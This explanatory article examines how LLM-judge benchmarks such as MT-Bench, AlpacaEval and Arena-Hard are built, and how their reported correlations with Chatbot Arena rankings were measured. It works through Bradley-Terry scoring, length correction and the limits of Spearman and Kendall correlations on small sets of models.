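# Validating LLM-judge benchmarks against human preference rankings such as Chatbot Arena

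## LLM-judge benchmarks, Chatbot Arena and the claim that links them

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any written request, and most requests have no single correct answer. Graders can mark a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, but no key exists for a travel blog post or advice on a difficult email. The people who build and buy LLMs still want to know which ones write better responses to such requests.

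Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models, read both answers and vote for the one they prefer. Its organisers turn the votes into a leaderboard. LLM-judge benchmarks, such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a language model instead of people to judge the answers, which is much cheaper. Each benchmark has a fixed set of prompts, an LLM judge that picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer, and a rule for turning the judge's verdicts into a ranking of models.

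The designers of LLM-judge benchmarks argue that their rankings can be trusted without human votes mainly because they almost match the Arena's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.98 between its ranking and the Arena's, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 98.6% for Arena-Hard and concludes that the benchmark reliably predicts how models will perform in use. Other researchers then cite such numbers as a credential. For example, *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training models from preference data, repeats the 0.98 when it introduces AlpacaEval. It is then easy to read a benchmark score as a measurement of human preference. Whether that reading is justified depends on how each of the two rankings is produced.

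### The four parts of an LLM-judge benchmark

Every such benchmark combines a set of prompts, a judge, a type of verdict and a method of aggregation. One prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is enough to show what each part does. The paper was an early systematic study of the practice and named it "LLM-as-a-judge".

The prompt begins with an exam question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market (the correct answer is that the money supply increases). The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained for conversation, produces three variations on the phrase "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B trained further on conversations, writes separate short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment.

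Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole exchange with both answers and asked which assistant had done better. GPT-4 wrote that the LLaMA answer was repetitive and that the Vicuna answer was relevant, accurate and more detailed.

Most readers would pick the same winner as GPT-4. But Vicuna's answer says that bond purchases may push mortgage and credit-card rates up, when they ordinarily push them down, and GPT-4 described the answer as accurate. The ranking uses only GPT-4's verdict, "B is better", which was correct, so it doesn't reflect the mistake in GPT-4's reasoning.

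That verdict was a comparison between two answers. Zheng and colleagues also describe judges that score a single answer, and judges that grade against a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Scores are simpler to collect, but they can miss small differences between two models and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge changes. Comparisons are harder to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For example, 20 models make 190 pairs, and 427 models make 90,951. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard avoid this problem by comparing every tested model with one fixed opponent, the anchor model.

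Aggregation turns the verdicts into one number per model. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the anchor's, and the average of those probabilities is the model's win rate. Suppose the bond prompt were one of the 805, with LLaMA as the anchor, and the judge put Vicuna's chance of being better at 0.95. The prompt would then add 0.95 to the sum that is divided by 805 to get Vicuna's win rate. A single verdict can change the win rate by at most about an eighth of a percentage point. The models are then ranked by win rate.

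A reported correlation describes only the combination of judge, prompts and other parts used to measure it. If someone replaces the judge with a newer model, or the general prompts with medical ones, the old figure no longer describes their benchmark.

### A battle on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects its evidence in battles between two models. A visitor writes a prompt, since the site offers no preset ones, and sees the two models' answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both until they form a preference. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

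Anonymity matters because a famous name could win votes by itself. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count towards the ranking if the voter knows which models they are looking at. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the platform's methods, explains that the organisers also filter out conversations in which a word such as "Claude" or "OpenAI" gives a model away. It adds that the site asks for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten because nobody could hold so many different voters to one grading standard.

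The Arena has the same four parts as an LLM-judge benchmark, but they are filled differently. Visitors supply the prompts, the person who wrote the prompt is usually the judge, each verdict is a comparison between two answers, and a statistical model aggregates the verdicts. Dubois and colleagues accordingly describe AlpacaEval as a low-cost approximation to the Arena. But every model in AlpacaEval answers the same 805 prompts, while different pairs of models on the Arena are compared on different collections of prompts. The statistical model is therefore needed to place all the models on a common scale.

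### From votes to scores

The reconstruction relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other. Written on the scale familiar from chess ratings, with R for a model's Arena score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

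For a model with a 100-point lead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. The model's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, and equal scores give 50%. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with natural exponentials and no factor of 400, which changes only the units. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change the predictions.

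The organisers compute the scores by finding the set of model strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. They estimate all the strengths together, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one, and a new vote between two models can slightly shift the score of a third.

The formula also converts gaps on the leaderboard into expected win rates. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first among text models with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. That seven-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 51%. Even against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points, the leader's expected win rate was only about 55%. A model can therefore rank first with a lead so small that a single user would need a great many comparisons to notice it.

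People often call Chatbot Arena's ratings Elo ratings, after the chess system, and at first they were. Elo adjusts two models' ratings after each vote, so the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. In December 2023 the organisers switched to a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes at once. Their reasons were more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) also argues on theoretical grounds that, if true strengths exist, the Bradley-Terry fit converges on them, while Elo ratings do not.

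That condition includes the statistical model's assumptions. The battles must be an unbiased sample of the comparisons the ranking is meant to describe. Each language model must have a single strength that holds against every opponent and on every kind of prompt. The comparisons must also form a connected network, so that some chain of battles links any language model to any other.

The formula assumes that each model has a single strength, so if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A must beat C 76% of the time. But suppose C is excellent at code, A is poor at it, and voters prefer A to C in only half of their battles. No set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the program finds the scores that fit them best. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that real win rates need not follow the formula, and note that suitably calculated confidence intervals remain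 valid in large samples. This is correct, but the intervals are then for the best-fitting scores, which exist whether or not each model has a single strength to estimate.

Chatbot Arena does not pair models evenly. Chiang and colleagues describe a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. To compensate, they weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would choose that pair, so that the scores estimate what even pairing would have produced. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and warned that a newer model could otherwise look stronger than it is. LMArena reports that the organisers' published code now includes a reweighting step for models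 with fewer battles.

Weights of this kind can correct for which models were paired, but not for who came to the site or what they asked. The mix of questions does change. Since May 2026 the Arena has counted votes from a scheme that turns 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these battles skew towards longer and harder prompts, including coding. It also records two new biases in the votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier turns of the chat. The organisers added a term for each bias to the regression. They have made no such correction for the change in prompts, and perhaps should not, since nobody has defined the right mix.

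Old models help keep the network connected. A model that left the site in 2023 was never paired with one released in 2026, so the two can be compared only through intermediate opponents. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) explains that battles against models no longer in the public table are still included in the calculation because they provide information about the models that remain.

### How large the Arena is, and why developers want a substitute

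The site began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under LMSYS, a research collective with members from several universities. Its first leaderboard, in LMSYS's launch post, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered eight days of voting and ranked LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, first. By November 2026, Vicuna-13B ranked 393rd of 427. LLaMA-13B, its opponent on the bond question, ranked 426th, so the voters and GPT-4 agreed on the order of at least those two models.

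Chatbot Arena moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. In 2025 its founders formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. On 28 January 2026 the company shortened the name to Arena, saying the platform had outgrown the "LM". Researchers still commonly write "Chatbot Arena".

Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes in January 2024. The text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026. In June 2026 the chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform, which also ranks systems that generate images, video and software, had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. The $100 million is annualised revenue from selling evaluations to customers that include the laboratories whose models the Arena ranks.

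Developers need a substitute for Arena votes because they cannot get them on demand. In early 2024 the site collected one to two thousand votes a day and had an average of about 8,000 per model. Collecting that many for one more model would have taken all of the site's votes for four to eight days. A team in the middle of training may want to compare dozens of versions of a model in a week, most of which it will never release. Li and colleagues put the price of an Arena-Hard run at $20 per model and list the Arena's cost only as "Very High". Dubois and colleagues write that the Arena cannot be used for model development because of the cost of running so many live human evaluations. A second team can also rerun a benchmark on the same prompts with the same judge, which it cannot do with a crowd of voters.

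### Agreement with a standard

The argument that connects LLM-judge rankings to human preference rankings relies on what psychologists who design tests call criterion validity. A test has criterion validity if its results agree with an accepted outside standard, the criterion. For instance, a short questionnaire for depression is useful in a clinic if it picks out the same patients as a long interview with a psychiatrist, even without a theory of why the questions work. But agreement with the interview is the only justification for using the questionnaire, and if psychiatrists routinely miss some form of the illness, a questionnaire that agrees with them perfectly will miss it too.

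The criterion for LLM-judge benchmarks is the Arena, which Dubois and colleagues call only a "silver standard". They concede that internet users may respond more to the surface of an answer than to qualities that are hard to check, such as whether it is true. They defend using the Arena because it was the largest public source of human evaluations available. That is a good reason to use it, but a larger number of votes does not remove a bias that most voters share.

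The claim that a benchmark measures human preference therefore raises two questions, and evidence on one is not evidence on the other. The first is whether the benchmark tracks the Arena. This can be checked by comparing two rankings, though the result may depend on which models are ranked, how close together they are and the date of the comparison. The second is whether the Arena tracks what we care about. There is no second ranking to check this against, and people want different things from a model. A company choosing a model to answer customers' tax questions, for example, needs correct answers. The Arena ranking reflects which answers visitors to a website liked better, on questions the visitors chose, and a visitor who did not know how bond purchases affect mortgage rates would have had no reason to mark Vicuna down.

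## How MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard produce a ranking, and the agreement they reported

Most of the evidence that LLM-judge benchmarks track human votes comes from the benchmarks' designers, who collected it in 2023 and 2024. The models they tested have long since been replaced, so the scores are out of date, but people still cite the agreement figures. The 85% for MT-Bench, 0.98 for AlpacaEval and 98.6% for Arena-Hard each measure something different against a different reference, so they can't be compared directly.

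### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench by hand, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Every question has two turns. In one question, the model writes a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The second turn tests whether a model can follow an instruction that depends on its earlier answer.

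GPT-4 marks each turn out of ten, with no anchor model for comparison, and a model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 marks. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. Training LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

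GPT-4 had known weaknesses as a judge. On ten math questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases, although it can solve basic problems of this kind when asked directly. Telling it to work out the solution before grading cut the failures to six, and showing it a solution it had generated separately cut them to three. GPT-4 was also sensitive to order, giving a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when two very similar answers were swapped. The team therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

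To check whether people agreed with GPT-4's verdicts, the team had six models answer all 80 questions and recruited 58 judges, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On the first turn, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree among themselves is based on these figures.

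Both percentages leave out ties, and the 85% also leaves out cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The 85% therefore covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, and these were the clearer cases. With all votes included, GPT-4 still matched the experts about as often as they matched each other (66% and 63%), where random verdicts would match 33% of the time. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

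When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed them GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the experts had missed, or they may have persuaded the experts by being fluent, whether or not they were right. GPT-4's praise for the "accurate" answer about bonds might have persuaded people in the same way.

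The team then ran the same check on 3,000 votes sampled from the Arena's first month, which covered nine models. GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included.

These figures all measure instance-level agreement, which is how often the judge and a person choose the same answer from a pair. None is a correlation between two rankings of models, and neither measure can be converted into the other. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60 of 100 prompts, and the judge disagrees with them on 15. If people preferred A on nine of those 15 and B on six, the judge gives A 57 wins and the order stays the same. If people preferred A on all 15, the judge gives A 45 wins and ranks B first. Instance-level agreement is 85% in both cases. Zheng and colleagues also plotted the models' average win rates under each kind of judge, and the curves for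 GPT-4 and for people were close together, but the six models differed so much in quality that this was to be expected.

### AlpacaEval and the length correction

AlpacaEval grew out of a tool for developing Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Its 805 instructions are meant to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's web demo. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the test sets of five earlier projects, including Open Assistant and a dataset from Anthropic. In the version that Dubois and colleagues corrected, GPT-4 Turbo is the anchor, and a judge based on the same model compares each tested model's answers with the anchor's.

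AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but at first did not correct for length, because the people in its data also preferred longer answers. This became a problem once it was a public leaderboard, because developers who wanted to rank higher could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer, without improving the model. Dubois and colleagues showed that adding "Answer with as much detail as possible" to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

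Their correction uses logistic regression, which adds up several effects and converts the sum into a probability. For a tested model m, an anchor b and an instruction x, the formula is:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference between the two models after accounting for the other effects. It corresponds to the difference between two strengths in the Bradley-Terry model.

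The second term is the length effect. ΔL is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the anchor's, and dividing it by s, the standard deviation of that difference, puts it on a common scale. The coefficient φ measures how much extra length helps this model with the judge. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length helps less. The first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76φ, and the second adds another 0.20φ.

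The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty. γ_x measures how difficult the instruction is for the anchor, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how strongly the tested model's chance of winning depends on that difficulty. For example, GPT-4 Turbo might be much stronger than a rival on code but only slightly stronger on recipes.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets ΔL to zero, which removes the second term, and averages what remains over all 805 instructions:

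length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

For example, a hypothetical model has a first term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8. If its answer to an instruction is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's, the length effect is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. Ignoring the third term, the sum is 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length effect, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model is favored over the anchor only because its answer is longer.

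The corrected figure is a prediction of what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been the same length, and it depends on the regression having separated length from quality. If a model's answers are longer because they contain something useful, the correction may remove some credit the model deserved.

The difficulty of each instruction is estimated once from all the models together. The other coefficients are then estimated separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the others' scores. Dubois and colleagues also added a small penalty on large values of φ, because a developer could inflate a model's corrected win rate by cutting its bad answers down to a few characters and leaving the good ones alone. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the team did this to GPT-4's answers,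 the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. The penalty lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, which was still above the raw rate.

As intended, the correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts, from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. On the leaderboard of 19 March 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, and several open models with long answers fell eight.

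Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's rankings with the Arena's for the 38 models that appeared in both. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 for the uncorrected win rates and 0.98 for the length-controlled ones. (*RainbowPO* gives the uncorrected figure as 0.93.) They chose Spearman, which uses only the order of the models, because win rates are not linearly related to Arena scores. They did not state the date of the Arena ranking or which category of prompts it covered.

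The gain from 0.94 to 0.98 is uncertain. The team's bootstrap test, which recomputes a result many times on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They had also tried two other ways to correct for length, which reached 0.95 and 0.96, and they preferred the regression partly because it did better on measures that included this correlation. The 0.98 is therefore the best of several results on the same 38 models. The smaller effect of the verbosity prompts is stronger evidence that the correction works.

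### Arena-Hard

Li and colleagues built a program, BenchBuilder, to find prompts hard enough to separate strong models. It started from 200,000 prompts that visitors had sent to the Arena and removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything not in English. It then turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

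GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The greeting "Yo, what up my brother" has none of them. A physics question about an accelerating aeroplane has all but creativity, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video has all seven. BenchBuilder discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. (An earlier account, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, puts the cut-off for topics at six.) BenchBuilder then drew 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

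This filter removes most of what people ask. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo score 75,000 Arena prompts, only 18% reached six points. The filtered prompts predicted the Arena ranking far better than unfiltered ones, even though a random sample better represents what visitors ask. Two random samples of 500 Arena prompts gave Spearman correlations of 64.7% and 72.5%, against 94.7% for Arena-Hard under the same conditions. For WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the correlation was 91.5% after filtering and 45.5% for a random sample. Filtering probably helps because almost any model can answer a greeting, so the verdict on such a prompt is close to random, and a benchmark of only 500 prompts has room for few of them.

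Arena-Hard compares each model's answers with those of an anchor, GPT-4-0314 (the March 2023 version of GPT-4), and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then chooses one of five verdicts: A is much better, A is slightly better, the two are about equal, B is slightly better, or B is much better. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. Arena-Hard fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, converts the resulting strengths into win rates against the anchor, and resamples the verdicts 100 times to get confidence intervals. In April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo led with a win rate of 82.6%, and LMSYS warned that a judge from the same family might have favoured it.

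The choice of judge made a large difference, even with the same prompts and anchor. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku rose from 41.5% to 56.1%, the open model Yi-34B rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, and the Spearman correlation with the Arena dropped to 77.0%. LMSYS read examples where the two judges disagreed and found Claude more lenient towards small errors, including those that ruin the answer to a coding or mathematics problem. Li and colleagues later got correlations of 70.5% with Llama 3 70B as judge and 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

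### Where the 98.6% comes from

The April 2024 post by LMSYS gave two main figures for Arena-Hard, 87.4% separability and 89.1% agreement. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap, and it uses no human votes. Agreement is how often the benchmark confidently orders two models as the Arena does, minus how often it confidently reverses them. Both figures cover the 20 highest-ranked Arena models that also had AlpacaEval results. The post measured agreement against the Arena's English-only ranking of 13 April 2024. The Spearman correlation, a separate measure, was 94.1% for the same comparison.

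LMSYS also tested how well Arena-Hard predicted the order of the 20 models in the full Arena data, compared with a sample of 20,000 of the Arena's own human votes on the same models. It used the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, where lower is better. Arena-Hard scored 0.07 and the human votes scored 0.08, so an LLM judge costing $25 per model predicted the Arena's order about as well as the sample of human votes did.

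In the paper, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 20 models and the same English ranking, and found a Spearman correlation of 93.2%. When they used a ranking based only on English battles with hard prompts, the correlation rose to 96.7%. They then applied style control, which separates the effect of length and formatting from model strength, to both the Arena votes and the benchmark's verdicts, and got the 98.6% reported in the abstract. They did not give a snapshot date for the last two reference rankings.

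Each change is defensible, because a benchmark made of hard prompts should be compared with votes on hard prompts, and there are good reasons to remove the effect of formatting from both rankings. But someone who reads that Arena-Hard has a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings will probably think of the ordinary leaderboard, and its correlation with the ordinary English leaderboard is 93.2%. Kendall's tau for that comparison is 80.0%, which means the two rankings order 19 of the 190 model pairs differently, compared with six pairs when style control and hard prompts are used.

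| Benchmark | Source | Measure | Result | Models | Arena snapshot | Reference category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Zheng and colleagues | Instance-level agreement, no ties | 85% | 6 | None | 58 human experts |
| GPT-4 judge on Arena votes | Zheng and colleagues | Instance-level agreement, no ties | 87% | 9 | Sample from first month, 2023 | Single-turn battles |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Dubois and colleagues | Spearman | 0.94 | 38 | Not stated | Not stated |
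| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Dubois and colleagues | Spearman | 0.98 | 38 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Arena-Hard | LMSYS | Separability | 87.4% | 20 | None | None |
| Arena-Hard | LMSYS | Agreement with confidence | 89.1% | 20 | 13 April 2024 | English |
| Arena-Hard | LMSYS | Spearman | 94.1% | 20 | 13 April 2024 | English |
| Arena-Hard | Li and colleagues | Spearman | 93.2% | 20 | 13 April 2024 | English |
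| Arena-Hard | Li and colleagues | Spearman | 96.7% | 20 | Not stated | English, hard prompts |
| Arena-Hard with style control | Li and colleagues | Spearman | 98.6% | 20 | Not stated | English, hard prompts, style control |

Li and colleagues also measured the two older benchmarks on their 20 models, and which one tracked the Arena better depended on the Arena ranking used. Against the English ranking, length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 91.9%, after an earlier 0.98 on 38 models, and MT-Bench reached 89.9%. Against the style-controlled ranking for hard prompts, MT-Bench was ahead, with 90.7% to AlpacaEval's 88.1%.

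Style control also changes which model ranks first on Arena-Hard. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists the November 2024 results with and without it. OpenAI's o1-mini came first without style control, at 92.0%. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first at 86.4%, and o1-mini, whose answers were about twice as long, dropped to fourth at 79.3%.

### Use and upkeep in 2026

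Researchers still use AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe both as popular and ran their 2026 experiments on them, but cite the MT-Bench paper only for background. They studied the anchor, the model that all others are compared against, and found that a very strong one makes many of a benchmark's prompts of little use for comparing the other models. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts.

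Arena-Hard 2.0 appeared in 2025 and has 750 prompts. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto* lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The anchor is probably o3-mini, since Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists that model at exactly 50, the score an anchor gets against itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* offers version 0.1's verdicts on 72 models as a research dataset.

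Li and colleagues listed MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as static and promised "Frequent Updates" for Arena-Hard, but LMArena's own data page, *Arena-Hard-Auto*, dates the last update to 1 May 2025.

LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* attributes the 98.6% correlation to version 2.0, but Li and colleagues measured it on version 0.1. That version used different prompts and a different judge, and the models they tested were from 2023 and early 2024.

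## What a rank correlation does and does not establish

The 98.6% quoted for Arena-Hard is a Spearman correlation, so it measures system-level agreement (how closely two rankings of whole models match). A benchmark can have a Spearman correlation of 0.985 with the Arena and still put the wrong model first and do slightly worse than a coin toss at ordering neighbouring models. A figure close to 100% therefore doesn't establish that the benchmark could replace the Arena in almost any decision.

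### How Spearman and Kendall count errors

To calculate Spearman's correlation, take the difference d between each model's places in the two rankings, square it, and add up the squares. With n models and no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders:

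τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Tau's denominator is the total number of pairs, so the two rankings disagree on (1 − τ)/2 of them. At a tau of 0.80, they disagree on one pair in ten.

Suppose the Arena ranks 20 models from 1 to 20, and a benchmark swaps the 1st and 2nd, the 3rd and 4th, and so on through the 19th and 20th. Every model is off by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 20 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 120/7,980, or 0.985. The benchmark reverses ten of the 190 pairs, so Kendall's tau is (180 − 10)/190, or 0.895.

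The benchmark ranks the wrong model first. It gets ten of the 19 pairs of neighbours wrong, about as many as a coin toss would. The correlation is high because the benchmark correctly orders the other 171 pairs, in which the models are at least two places apart.

Very different mistakes can produce the same Spearman correlation. If the benchmark drops the best model to fifth place and changes nothing else, that model contributes 16 to Σd² and the four models that move up contribute one each. The total is again 20, so the correlation is still 0.985, but tau rises to 0.958 because only four pairs are reversed. If the benchmark instead lifts the worst model from 20th place to 16th, both correlations stay the same, even though the top 15 places are correct. Neither formula gives extra weight to the top of the table, where most readers look.

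Because Spearman squares the rank differences, it can also stay high despite many small errors. On the 20 models that Li and colleagues used, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench had similar Spearman correlations with the English Arena ranking, 91.9% and 89.9%. Their Kendall taus were further apart, at 77.9% and 64.2%, because AlpacaEval ordered 21 of the 190 model pairs differently from the Arena and MT-Bench ordered 34 differently.

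### How much 20 models can show

A correlation calculated on a few models is an estimate, and another set of models would have given a different one. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ · ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about √(1.06 / (n − 3))

With 20 models, a Spearman correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.96. To calculate this, Fisher's transformation converts 0.90 to a z of 1.47. The standard error is 0.25, so the interval for z runs from 0.98 to 1.96, which is then converted back to correlations.

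MT-Bench's 89.9% is almost exactly this case. For Arena-Hard's 93.2% against the English ranking, the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.83 to 0.97, so the two intervals mostly overlap. Overlap is only a rough test here because the benchmarks were compared on the same models. A bootstrap of the difference, like the one Dubois and colleagues ran for AlpacaEval, would be more sensitive. Still, a gap of three points on 20 models is weak evidence that one benchmark tracks the Arena better than another.

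The interval also assumes that the models were drawn independently from a larger population, but 12 of the 20 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, and several were successive versions of the same model. If a judge overrates the style of one Claude model, it probably overrates the next one too. Twenty related models therefore provide less information than 20 unrelated ones, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

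### Why a wide field raises the correlation

Adding models of very different quality raises a benchmark's correlation with human rankings even if the benchmark does not improve. Conversely, a correlation falls when the sample covers only a narrow part of the range, which statisticians call range restriction. An entrance exam may predict grades well across all applicants but poorly among admitted students, because they all scored high on the exam.

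Suppose the 20 models fall into four tiers of five, and a benchmark always orders the tiers correctly but orders the models within each tier at random. The benchmark is useless for choosing between two models in the same tier, yet its Spearman correlation averages 0.94 and its tau averages 0.79, because 150 of the 190 pairs contain models from different tiers.

Those are close to Arena-Hard's actual results against the English ranking, 93.2% and 80.0%. The two correlations alone therefore cannot rule out that Arena-Hard ordered similar models at random, though they don't show that it did. This matters because the people who most need a cheap substitute for the Arena are often developers comparing versions of one model, which would all be in the same tier.

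The effect is just as strong when there are no tiers. Imagine a benchmark that estimates each model's Arena score with a typical error of 30 points. If s is the standard deviation of the true scores in the sample, the expected Pearson correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, is:

r = s / √(s² + 30²)

With the same benchmark and the same errors, r is 0.96 for a sample of models with a standard deviation of 100 points, but 0.55 for a sample with a standard deviation of 20 points. The first fifteen models on the Arena in November 2026 spanned only 34 points. If they were evenly spaced, their standard deviation would be about 10 points and the correlation about 0.3.

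A high correlation across a wide range of models is good evidence that the benchmark can distinguish strong models from weak ones, which may be all some users need, but it is poor evidence that the benchmark can correctly rank models of similar strength.

### BenchBench

Perlitz and colleagues at IBM measured the effect of these choices in *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024), better known by the name of its software, BenchBench. They collected results for over 200 models on more than 40 benchmarks, including the Arena, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and tests with answer keys, such as MMLU. They then recalculated the agreement between pairs of benchmarks while varying the models, the reference benchmark and the measure of correlation.

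Kendall's tau between the Arena and MT-Bench rankings ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models included. At 0.65 the two rankings disagree on about one pair of models in six, and at 0.99 on one in 200. An author could honestly report either figure. Tau varied most for the smallest sets of models, where its standard deviation approached 0.25. Five models make only ten pairs, so a single reversal lowers tau by 0.2.

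Perlitz and colleagues also compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours, such as the models ranked third to seventh. Agreement was lower among neighbours, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller, as range restriction predicts. But closeness did not fully explain the results, because agreement also varied with the models' place in the ranking. Averaged over pairs of benchmarks, tau was just below 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. The researchers suggested that unreliable scores might be part of the reason, but drew no strong conclusion. These averages include benchmarks that test quite different abilities, so they do not measure how well an LLM-judge benchmark tracks the Arena.

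The correlation also depended on the choice of reference. On 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval 2 had a tau of 0.82 with the Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both references are supposed to measure the general quality of a chat model's answers.

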